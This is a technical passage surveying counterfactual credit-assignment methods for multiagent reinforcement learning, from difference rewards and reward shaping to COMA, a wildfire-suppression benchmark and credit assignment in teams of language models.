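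Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer changed the training instead of the reward in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*. Their teams of neural-network agents practised on a series of problems that varied the size of the area and the number of agents a task required. This helped them learn complex tasks whose rewards were otherwise too rare to learn from. Unlike D++, a curriculum can leave the final reward unchanged, but someone must design the sequence of problems.

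### Noise from exploration

A learner has to explore by trying actions that look worse than its current best, and this exploration disturbs the other agents. The air-traffic agents each explored a quarter of the time. In a team of 20 such agents, there would be only about 0.4% of rounds in which none of an agent's 19 teammates explored.

WLU removes this noise only when the teammates' actions don't affect what the agent contributes. Suppose a team of 20 agents earns 10 only if all of them hold their positions, and one agent could instead do a separate job worth 2. If the other 19 each leave a tenth of the time, they are all in place in only 13.5% of rounds. The agent's average WLU for holding its position is then 1.35, so it learns to take the other job. That is the right choice while its teammates explore, but once they stop, the team earns 2 instead of 10.

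Chris HolmesParker, Adrian Agogino and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy called CLEAN, short for "coordinated learning without exploratory action noise", in 2013. Every agent takes the action it currently believes is best. Each one then privately picks an alternative $c_i$ and calculates

$$G(c_i, a_{-i}) - G(a),$$

which is how much better the team would have done if the agent had taken the alternative. Agents explore only in these calculations, so no agent's experiments disturb the others. In the example, all 20 agents hold their positions, and the agent with another job available calculates a reward of $2 - 10 = -8$ for taking it.

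This calculation gives the WLU for the alternative, with the agent's current favourite as the reference action. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the alternative, so the calculation ranks the agent's options in the same order as $G$. Some noise remains because teammates still change their favourites as they learn.

CLEAN needs an accurate formula or simulator for $G$ even more than ordinary WLU does. A real measurement can supply the first term in WLU, but in CLEAN that term must always be calculated, because the team never takes the alternative action. If the formula gives a good action too low a value, the agents may never try it and discover the error.

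### Adding hints to the reward

Learning can also be slow because rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these can teach the wrong behavior. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, recall an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It got a bonus for each moment it stayed upright, and learned to ride in circles.

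Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that gives a rough value to each state, such as how close the bicycle is to its goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, its reward becomes

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over a whole episode, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving

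$$\text{original total} + \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_T$ the last. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end, the total changes by an amount that the agent can't influence. Riding in circles earns nothing extra. Earlier work had shown that this also preserves the Nash equilibria when there are several agents, although it can change which one they reach.

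The shaping potential $\Phi$ is different from the potential of a potential game. $\Phi$ is a hint about which states are promising, and the designer can choose almost any function for it. A game's potential is a function of the joint action that has to match every agent's incentives. Under WLU that function is $G$, and the designer can still add a shaping potential.

Devlin and colleagues tested two combinations of WLU and reward shaping. The first, DRiP, adds a shaping potential to WLU. The second, CaP, starts from the team reward and uses WLU's counterfactual, the value of $G$ without the agent, as the shaping potential. WLU subtracts this value at each step, whereas CaP adds it when the agent enters a state and subtracts it at the next step. CaP requires no more knowledge of the problem than WLU does.

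The first test resembles the bar problem. A hundred agents choose among five sections of a beach, and a section with $x$ visitors is worth $x\,e^{-x/7}$. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a $G$ of about 10.3. An even spread gives 5.7. Agents could stay put or move one section at a time, and the reference action was being absent from the beach. Over 30 runs, selfish rewards did worst, followed by the team reward, then CaP, and WLU did best.

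DRiP did best and converged 23.8 times faster than WLU alone. But the hint specified a section for each agent, and with these settings following it produced the best arrangement, so the speed-up shows that agents can use a hint that contains the answer. The results with other hints are more informative. A hint that attracted agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final $G$ under both WLU and the team reward. Still, agents with WLU and this bad hint ended up doing as well as agents with the team reward and the most helpful hint.

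In the second test, four agents moved around a grid to observe four points of interest. Three points were worth 1 and the fourth, chosen at random, was worth 5. Only the closest observation of each point counted towards $G$, while an agent's selfish reward counted everything it observed. On a 10 × 10 grid, selfish rewards did as well as WLU. On a 100 × 100 grid, where agents could see up to 10 squares and their moves failed 5% of the time, selfish rewards did clearly better than WLU.

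Devlin and colleagues attribute the smaller grid's result to the lack of conflict between agents, which makes the selfish reward a clear signal and fairly harmless. A further reason may be that an agent gets no WLU for approaching a point if a teammate is already closer, so it learns less about where the points are. A hint that encouraged agents to leave the centre, where they all started, raised WLU's result on the large grid by 196% and put it ahead of every other reward. Without the hint, agents trained with WLU seem to have had trouble finding points worth observing on that grid.

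They also warn that WLU can change the equilibria in some problems. This can happen over several steps, when teammates react to an agent's earlier actions, as in the leader-follower experiment. CaP keeps the equilibria of the team reward even then, so Devlin and colleagues recommend it when a designer needs that guarantee.

### Trials on physical robots

In a simulation, the designer has an exact formula for $G$ and can replay any round without one of the agents, but neither is true with real robots. Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka (2019), in *Swarms Can be Rational*, tested how much of WLU can still be used under those conditions, with teams of four and eight small cylindrical robots called Krembots. The robots searched for stations, collected pucks and took them to a home base. They could detect a collision and tell another robot from a wall, but they couldn't communicate or work out where they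 were.

The robots learned whether to back away for half a second or ten seconds after each collision. Douchan and colleagues argue that a team collects more when its robots spend a smaller share of their time avoiding one another. They derive each robot's WLU from that share, with the robot's absence as the reference action. The WLU depends on the robot's own avoidance time and on the extra avoidance time it causes its teammates, which it can't observe.

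The robots therefore used one of two estimates. The simpler one assumes that a robot has no effect on its teammates, which makes the reward purely selfish. The other uses the robot's own experience of collisions to guess the delay to each affected robot, then multiplies that delay by the number of robots affected. In hour-long runs, with only the last 15 minutes counted, both estimates improved on an earlier learning method. Part of the improvement came from a new learning rule that gives more weight to longer intervals between collisions. The trial did not include the team reward, so it shows that robots can learn from a crude approximation of WLU, but not that WLU caused the improvement.

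Douchan and colleagues compared payoffs in a simulated warehouse, where robots carried letters to stations that assembled words. They ran more than 100 simulations per reward. Among the rewards estimated from the number of letters delivered, WLU did better than the team reward, selfish rewards and the aristocrat utility. But all the rewards based on time spent avoiding collisions did better than this WLU, including the one that ignores teammates. The number of letters delivered between two collisions is probably a noisy measure, while a robot can time its own manoeuvres precisely. A simple learner can evidently do better with a well-measured substitute for $G$ than with a poor estimate of the right payoff.

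The Krembot trial took place in a test arena, and none of these studies tried WLU in a working network, airspace or warehouse.

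## Training neural-network agents over many steps

The proof that WLU creates a potential game covers a single round of choices. Neural-network agents usually act over an episode of many steps, such as a battle or a fire. The team earns a reward at each step, and $G$ is the total over the episode. An agent trained to maximise the sum of its difference rewards at each step, which is the obvious extension of WLU, can learn to favour actions that lower $G$.

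### Why the proof fails

Let $R(s_t, a_t)$ be the team's reward at step $t$, when the world is in state $s_t$ and the agents take joint action $a_t$. Agent $i$'s difference rewards add up to

$$\sum_t R(s_t, a_t) - \sum_t R(s_t, (r_i, a_{-i,t})).$$

The first sum is $G$. In the one-shot proof, the subtracted term cancels because it does not depend on the agent's own action. Here it contains $s_t$, a state that the agent's earlier actions helped to create, so the agent can raise its payoff by making the counterfactual worse.

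Suppose a job worth 1 to the team has to be done at the second of two steps, and a backup machine will do it if the agent doesn't. At the first step, the agent can leave the backup alone or destroy it, which lowers the team's reward by 0.5. The reference action is to do nothing, and the agent always does the job at the second step.

If the agent leaves the backup alone, the team earns 0 and then 1. The agent's difference reward is 0 at both steps, because the backup would have done the job anyway. If the agent destroys the backup, its difference reward is −0.5 at the first step and 1 at the second, because without the agent nobody would do the job. Destroying the backup therefore lowers the team's total from 1 to 0.5 but raises the agent's total from 0 to 0.5.

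The same calculation discourages useful preparation. Suppose charging a shared battery lowers the team's reward by 0.5 at one step and raises it by 1 at the next, whatever the agent does then. Charging raises $G$ by 0.5 in total. But the battery's value appears in both terms at the second step and cancels, so the agent's reward includes only the loss of 0.5, and the agent leaves the battery uncharged.

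Neither problem arises if the agent's actions have no effect on later states. In most tasks that people use reinforcement learning for, they do.

### Three remedies

One solution is to treat the agent's whole policy, the rule by which it chooses actions throughout the episode, as a single action. Let $J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the expected total when agent $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. The designer picks a reference policy $\rho_i$ and pays

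$$J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - J(\rho_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

The second term doesn't contain $\pi_i$, so the one-shot proof applies again. Teammates keep the same policies in the counterfactual, but their actions may change because they respond to what happens there. In the leader-follower bar problem, for example, the followers would follow their leader to its reference night.

This payoff creates what Garrido-Merchán calls a Markov potential game. When one agent changes its policy in such a game, its long-run payoff and a common potential change by the same amount from every starting state. Agents that each follow their own policy gradient then converge to a Nash equilibrium. The method requires an extra simulated episode for each agent. The real and simulated episodes may also diverge, and then less of the noise from teammates cancels.

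The designer can still hand out this payoff step by step. Let $W(s)$ be the total the team would expect from state $s$ onwards if agent $i$ followed its reference policy from there, with $W = 0$ once the episode is over. Without discounting, the agent receives

$$R(s_t, a_t) + W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t)$$

at each step. This is potential-based reward shaping, with the long-run counterfactual as the shaping potential, so the payments add up to the episode's total minus $W(s_0)$. Destroying the backup lowers $W$ from 1 to 0, so the agent immediately gets $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$. Doing the job later earns it 1, for a total of −0.5. If it leaves the backup alone, it gets 0 at both steps.

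Wolpert and Tumer's remedy, described earlier, is to replace the agent's effect set, which is everything its starting state can influence, with fixed values. In the example, the effect set is the agent's actions and the backup's condition. If they are replaced with "idle" and "intact", the counterfactual total is always 1, and destroying the backup lowers the agent's reward by 0.5. This method avoids simulating how the world would have reacted, but it requires knowing what the agent affects. Over a hundred steps the agent could affect nearly everything, and replacing everything gives the team reward again.

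The third remedy, which most neural-network methods use, keeps the reward unchanged but changes how the agent learns from it. Before updating the agent's policy, the training program subtracts a baseline from the long-run value of the action the agent chose. The baseline depends on the current state and the teammates' current actions. The table compares the remedies in the backup example. The last row assumes that the agent is currently equally likely to leave or destroy the backup.

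| Quantity | Leave the backup | Destroy the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Team's total | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difference rewards summed over both steps | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whole-episode reference policy (idle) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Effect set replaced (idle, backup intact) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Baseline subtracted from long-run value, first step | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) tried to learn which delayed effects matter. They trained teams for simulated battles, where moving a unit changes its position immediately and the enemy's response a step later. Their method, LEICA, learns to predict that response and gives agents extra reward for changes likely to steer it. Teams trained this way did better against unfamiliar opponents, but the tests measured wins, so they don't show whether each agent got the right amount of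 credit.

### COMA's baseline

The best-known method with such a baseline is COMA, short for "counterfactual multi-agent", which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, built for games where nobody can rerun a moment without one of the agents. It trains a critic, a neural network that estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward if the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policies. Agent $i$'s credit for its action is

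$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_b \pi_i(b)\, Q(s, (b, a_{-i})),$$

where $\pi_i(b)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $b$ in its current situation. This has the form of the aristocrat utility, with a long-run value in place of the immediate reward.

In the backup example, the long-run value at the first step is 1 for leaving the backup and 0.5 for destroying it. If the agent chooses between them by coin toss, the baseline is 0.75, which gives the credits in the table. The critic's values already include the reward lost by destroying the backup, so the agent can't gain by making a later counterfactual worse.

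A policy gradient multiplies the credit for an action by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)$, the direction in which the network's settings have to move to make that action more likely. Write $B$ for the baseline. With the state and the teammates' actions fixed, its average contribution to the update is

$$\sum_b \pi_i(b)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(b)\, B = B\, \nabla \sum_b \pi_i(b) = B\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Suppose an agent works with probability 0.8. The update to that probability has a multiplier of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ when the agent works and $-1/0.2 = -5$ when it doesn't. The average multiplier is $0.8 \times 1.25 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0$, so a baseline of any size leaves the average update unchanged. A good baseline makes individual updates less noisy.

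The calculation requires $B$ to be independent of the action that the update concerns. $B$ can depend on earlier actions through the current state, because those actions get credit in their own updates. Summed difference rewards don't meet this requirement. The credit for destroying the backup includes the term subtracted at the next step, which the destruction has changed.

Because the baseline averages out, COMA also avoids the circularity of the aristocrat utility described earlier, where the payoff changes whenever the policy does. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, which can still be poor, if the critic has a suitable form and learns fast enough compared with the policies, among other conditions.

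The critic has access to the full state and every agent's actions, but only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. To keep the critic network small, Foerster and colleagues give it the actions of an agent's teammates as input and have it output one value for each action that agent could take. For five agents with ten actions each, the network needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

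The COMA experiments used small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent per unit and a field of view limited to firing range. Every agent received the same reward, based mainly on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and wins. The table gives average win percentages over 35 training runs. "Ordinary baseline" means a central critic with a baseline that is the same for every agent. The independent learners used a critic that evaluated each agent only from that agent's own observations, and the table gives the result for the better of two versions.

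| Team | COMA | Ordinary baseline | Independent learners | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

The second column is the fairest test of the counterfactual, and COMA scores 4 to 10 points higher than it in every battle. The 95% intervals overlap in all the battles except the one with wraiths. With the mixed team, all the learners did worse than a simple rule by which units advance and attack one enemy at a time. These teams are small, and Foerster and colleagues expected critics to be harder to train for large ones.

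### Exact difference rewards against a learned critic

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Dr.Reinforce, a method that needs no critic when the reward function is known. A critic has to estimate all future reward, and it is trained on targets that depend partly on its own changing estimates. Dr.Reinforce instead calculates an exact difference reward at every step, using the average reward over the agent's own possible actions as the counterfactual, and adds up the results. When the reward function is unknown, a second version trains a network to predict the immediate reward and calculates the differences from those predictions.

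The experiments used two tasks on a 10 × 10 grid. In one, rovers had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. In the other, a team of predators had to keep at least one member within one cell of a randomly moving prey. Each method had ten training runs, with learning rates tuned on teams of three and kept for larger teams.

The exact version learned good policies at every team size. In the rover task, the version with a learned reward matched it with three agents and fell behind in larger teams, but beat COMA at every size. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than independent learners that used the team reward.

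Castellini and colleagues then checked the networks' predictions, estimating the true values for COMA's critic by playing each situation forward 100 times. The critic's errors were larger than the reward network's, especially in the rover task. In the predator task, the critic's predictions became very accurate for large teams, but the policies were poor. Castellini and colleagues suggest that the critic had accurately learned the value of a bad policy and could not guide the agents to a better one.

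Exact rewards did better than learned values in the experiments, but the theory for Dr.Reinforce doesn't hold over several steps. The paper includes a proof that summing the difference rewards amounts to subtracting an unbiased baseline. But the baseline includes later states, and the proof wrongly assumes that these don't depend on the action the update is for.

Subtracting an average over the agent's own actions makes the difference rewards at later steps average out to zero, as with the aristocrat utility. The expected update for an action therefore depends only on the reward at its own step, so this training would not, on average, encourage an agent to charge the battery. Both grid tasks reward the team at every step according to where the agents are, so using only the immediate reward may have been good enough.

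### The wildfire study

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of exact and learned counterfactuals. It introduces FLARE, a simulator that can replay any moment of a fire with different actions and the same random events. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, each agent picks one of 20 combinations of a move and a way of suppressing the fire. The agents see only their surroundings and a coarse summary of the whole fire.

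Under the rules, what one agent can do depends on the others. For example, an aircraft can't drop water next to a ground crew, and a fireline, a strip cleared of fuel, has to start from the edge of the map or from another line. The team's reward at each step is minus the burning added in that step. The burn score is the burning time of each cell, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

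The study compared four kinds of feedback:

- **Team reward.** Every agent gets the same number.
- **Local reward.** An agent is paid for each cell it treats in or next to the fire.
- **Replayed difference reward.** The simulator replays the step without the agent's suppression, and the agent gets the burning that its suppression prevented.
- **Learned credit.** A critic like COMA's supplies the credit, with no replay.

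The first three used the same learning algorithm, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), and differed only in the reward. Learned credit used the same policy network and training budget but replaced MAPPO's own credit with the critic's. Each kind of feedback had eight training runs, with matching random seeds, and each trained team then fought the same 30 new fires. The scores below are averages of the middle four of the eight runs.

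| Feedback | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | 24.7% |
| Replayed difference reward | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | 27.0% |

The replayed difference reward beat each of the others in all eight pairs of runs. Its advantage over the team reward was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 7.7. The local reward, which needs no counterfactual, gave about a third of that gain. But it rewards both agents when two treat the same cell, and it rewards work that saves nothing.

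The result held when ground crews had to carry and refill their water and firelines could also start from burned ground. With both changes, burn scores were 11.3% for the replayed difference reward, 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the team reward. In an earlier version of the simulator, teams trained with replay also did best among the trained teams in five scenarios. They had not trained on four of these, which included larger fires and fires with several starting points. A scripted strategy that used information about the whole fire beat them in two of the five.

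When Moghaddasi drew random events separately for the real and counterfactual steps, instead of using the same events in both, the variance of the difference reward rose 934-fold. Almost half the rewards were negative, even though suppression can never increase burning.

FLARE's difference reward can fail over many steps because every replay starts from a fire the agents helped to shape. Suppose a crew can put a fire out now and prevent 3 units of burning at this step, or hold it back for ten steps and prevent 1 unit at each. The crew earns a total of 3 for putting the fire out and 10 for keeping it going. It also earns nothing at the time for cutting a fireline well ahead of the fire, as with the charged battery. The agents still did better on the burn score, which doesn't have these faults, so the difference reward's clearer signal must have outweighed any bad incentives. Moghaddasi suggests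 extending the replay over several steps, which would credit firelines properly, but has not tested this.

### Why the learned critic failed

Learned credit did no better than the team reward, and did worse in seven of the eight pairs. This was partly because the program limited each action's score to between −10 and 10 before turning the scores into probabilities. In four of the eight runs, every score ended up outside that range, where the policy stops changing.

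Removing the limit did not help. All eight retrained teams burned more than their counterparts with the team reward, at 27.3% against 26.6%. Training the critic on replayed one-step outcomes of actions the agents had not taken gave 26.9%. Separate outputs for each type of agent made no difference in a three-run trial, and neither did twelve other settings under the earlier rules.

Moghaddasi then evaluated four critics from runs that had not got stuck. From a saved moment, the simulator tried each of one agent's 20 actions 16 times, running to the end of the fire each time. The critics did well on the usual test, explaining 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 16 times too large. With 64 replays per action, at moments earlier in the fire, it was 20 to 42 times too large. The ratio grew because noise in the replays inflates the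 measured credit, and more replays reduce that noise.

A critic can predict the return well and still misjudge the credit for one action, because the credit is so much smaller than the return. Most of the variation in a fire's outcome comes from things like where the fire starts and how far it has already spread. At the moments graded, the critics' typical error in predicting the return was about 80 to 160 times the typical credit for one action. An error of that size hardly affects the prediction for a whole fire, but it can hide the difference between two actions by one agent.

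The critic is also trained on only one outcome at each moment, the result of the joint action the team took. It can fit those outcomes perfectly and still be wrong about the other 19 actions an agent could have taken, because it has to estimate their values from other moments. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 graded cases, all 20 actions led to the same result in every replay, but the critic still gave them different amounts of credit.

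An overestimate by a constant factor would not have hurt training, because the algorithm rescales credit before using it. The ranking of actions matters more, but the evidence on it is incomplete. Even 256 replays per action, tried for one critic, were too noisy to show which of an agent's actions were best. However, each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a typical correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. Untrained critics did the same. It seems unlikely that the same ranking would suit both a bulldozer and an aircraft, so the critics had probably learned little about individual agents.

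This is consistent with the StarCraft results, where teams had at most five units and a single action could matter more. But it suggests that a critic's accuracy in predicting returns is a poor guide to how well it assigns credit.

### Removing an agent from a team of language models

In a team of language models, an action is a whole message, and later agents read what earlier ones wrote. A designer can delete one agent's message, run the rest of the team again and compare the results. Two studies from 2026 trained teams this way, with different outcomes.

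Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, used two agents to solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Solver also answers each problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is the team's result minus this solo result. The Thinker therefore gets no credit for helping with a problem that the Solver could do anyway. Without the Solver there would be no answer, so the Solver's credit instead combines the team's result with its own solo result.

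The solo attempt doesn't use the Thinker's current message, so the subtraction leaves the Thinker's average update the same as under the team reward, for the same reason as with COMA's baseline. Any improvement must come from less noise, from the further adjustments that Li and colleagues make to the raw credit, or from the Solver's separate reward.

Subtracting the solo attempt's result isn't guaranteed to reduce noise either. The paper gives a condition under which it reduces variance compared with a team reward that has nothing subtracted. But GRPO, the main training algorithm in the study, already compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. If the team and the lone Solver each get a problem right 90% of the time, independently, subtracting the Solver's result from the team's doubles the variance for that problem, from 0.09 to 0.18.

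With GRPO, counterfactual credit beat the team reward on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models tested. Across all the benchmarks, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. Differences on small benchmarks were large in both directions, and on AMC23 one model gained 15 points while another lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm, and in a team that combined two different models, counterfactual credit did better in 7 comparisons, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. It also needed extra runs, so the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Li and colleagues conclude only that such credit is often useful.

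In the second study, the team reward worked better than the counterfactual reward. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained four copies of a medical model to describe chest X-rays. Three agents report on the left, right and centre of the chest, and a fourth combines their notes into the final report. The team reward measures how well that report agrees with a radiologist's in its findings and wording. In the counterfactual version, each of the first three agents is rewarded by how much the team reward drops when the fourth agent rewrites the report without that agent's notes. The fourth agent still receives the team reward.

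On two collections of X-rays, the team reward gave better reports by all seven measures. For example, its score for correctly identified findings was 0.556 against 0.518 on the first collection and 0.516 against 0.478 on the second. The team has only four agents and finishes in one pass, so the team reward may not have been very noisy.

### Why a deleted message is a poor counterfactual

Baba and colleagues blame the unfamiliar context created by deleting an agent's notes. The fourth agent has learned to combine three sets of notes. Given only two, it might leave out part of the chest, invent findings or look at the X-ray more closely to make up for the gap. Suppose a report scores 0.8 with the left agent's notes, 0.7 with mediocre notes in their place, and 0.4 with none. Deletion gives the left agent a credit of 0.4, but 0.3 of that arises because the fourth agent handles missing notes badly.

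Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure how unfamiliar the context becomes when an agent is deleted. They compare what a later agent reads with the first agent present and with it deleted, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution of texts) to 1 (no overlap). If the later agent reads the first agent's message word for word, the distance is at least 1 minus the probability that the first agent would have written the empty message itself. That probability is normally close to zero, so the distance is close to 1, and more runs can't reduce it.

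However, they show that the resulting error is the same for every message the deleted agent might have written. In the example, good and bad notes from the left agent would both get 0.3 too much, so the difference between their rewards would still be right. The error distorts comparisons between agents, but it gives no agent a reason to write worse notes. An unfamiliar context can therefore explain the radiology result only indirectly, most plausibly through noise. If the fourth agent behaves erratically when notes are missing, the rewritten report has less in common with the original. Less of the teammates' noise then cancels, and the rewriting adds noise of its own.

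The difference in training may also matter. Li and colleagues reward their Solver partly for its solo answers, so its training favors staying good at working without the Thinker. Baba and colleagues reward their fourth agent only for reports written from all three sets of notes.

### Replaying with a different message

Chen and colleagues replace an agent's message instead of deleting it. Their method, C3, returns to the point where the agent was about to write, samples several plausible messages, and runs the rest of the team to the end with each one. The credit for a message is its average result minus the average for the alternatives. C3 uses the same remedy as COMA, but it measures the values instead of estimating them with a critic. Later agents also read only the kind of text they are used to.

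The replay is exact if the recorded text contains everything that affects what happens next, as it does when a team communicates only through a shared transcript. It is also exact if the record includes all tool results, memory and decisions about who speaks next, and the program restores them. It is not exact if an agent has changed something outside the record, such as a live website.

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two agents, in which one plans a solution and the other carries it out. They used C3 to rank alternative plans from four runs of each, then compared the result with a separate ranking based on 16 runs of each. The rank correlation was 0.69, almost as high as the 0.73 between two separate 16-run rankings. A critic trained on the runs that C3 used reached 0.29. When they trained the team with C3, accuracy on MATH500 was 8.3 points higher than with the stronger of two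 existing methods, over five training runs. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, because each replay repeats only the part of the conversation after the replaced message.

Four runs per message were enough here, while 256 runs per action were too few in the wildfire study. A plan that the other agent reads in full can determine whether the answer is right. A single move by one of eight firefighting agents, at one of up to 100 steps, usually changes so little that randomness in the fire hides its effect.

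The noise in C3's credit does not grow with the number of agents as such. With $n$ alternatives and $c$ runs for each, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c} \cdot \frac{n}{n-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the final result once the message is fixed. Four alternatives with four runs each give $\sigma^2/3$. In tests on six teams with 2 to 10 messages per problem, the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times what the formula predicts. But the cost does grow with the number of messages. A budget of eight runs per problem, spread evenly over five messages, leaves fewer than two for each, and a message with no alternative has nothing to be compared with.
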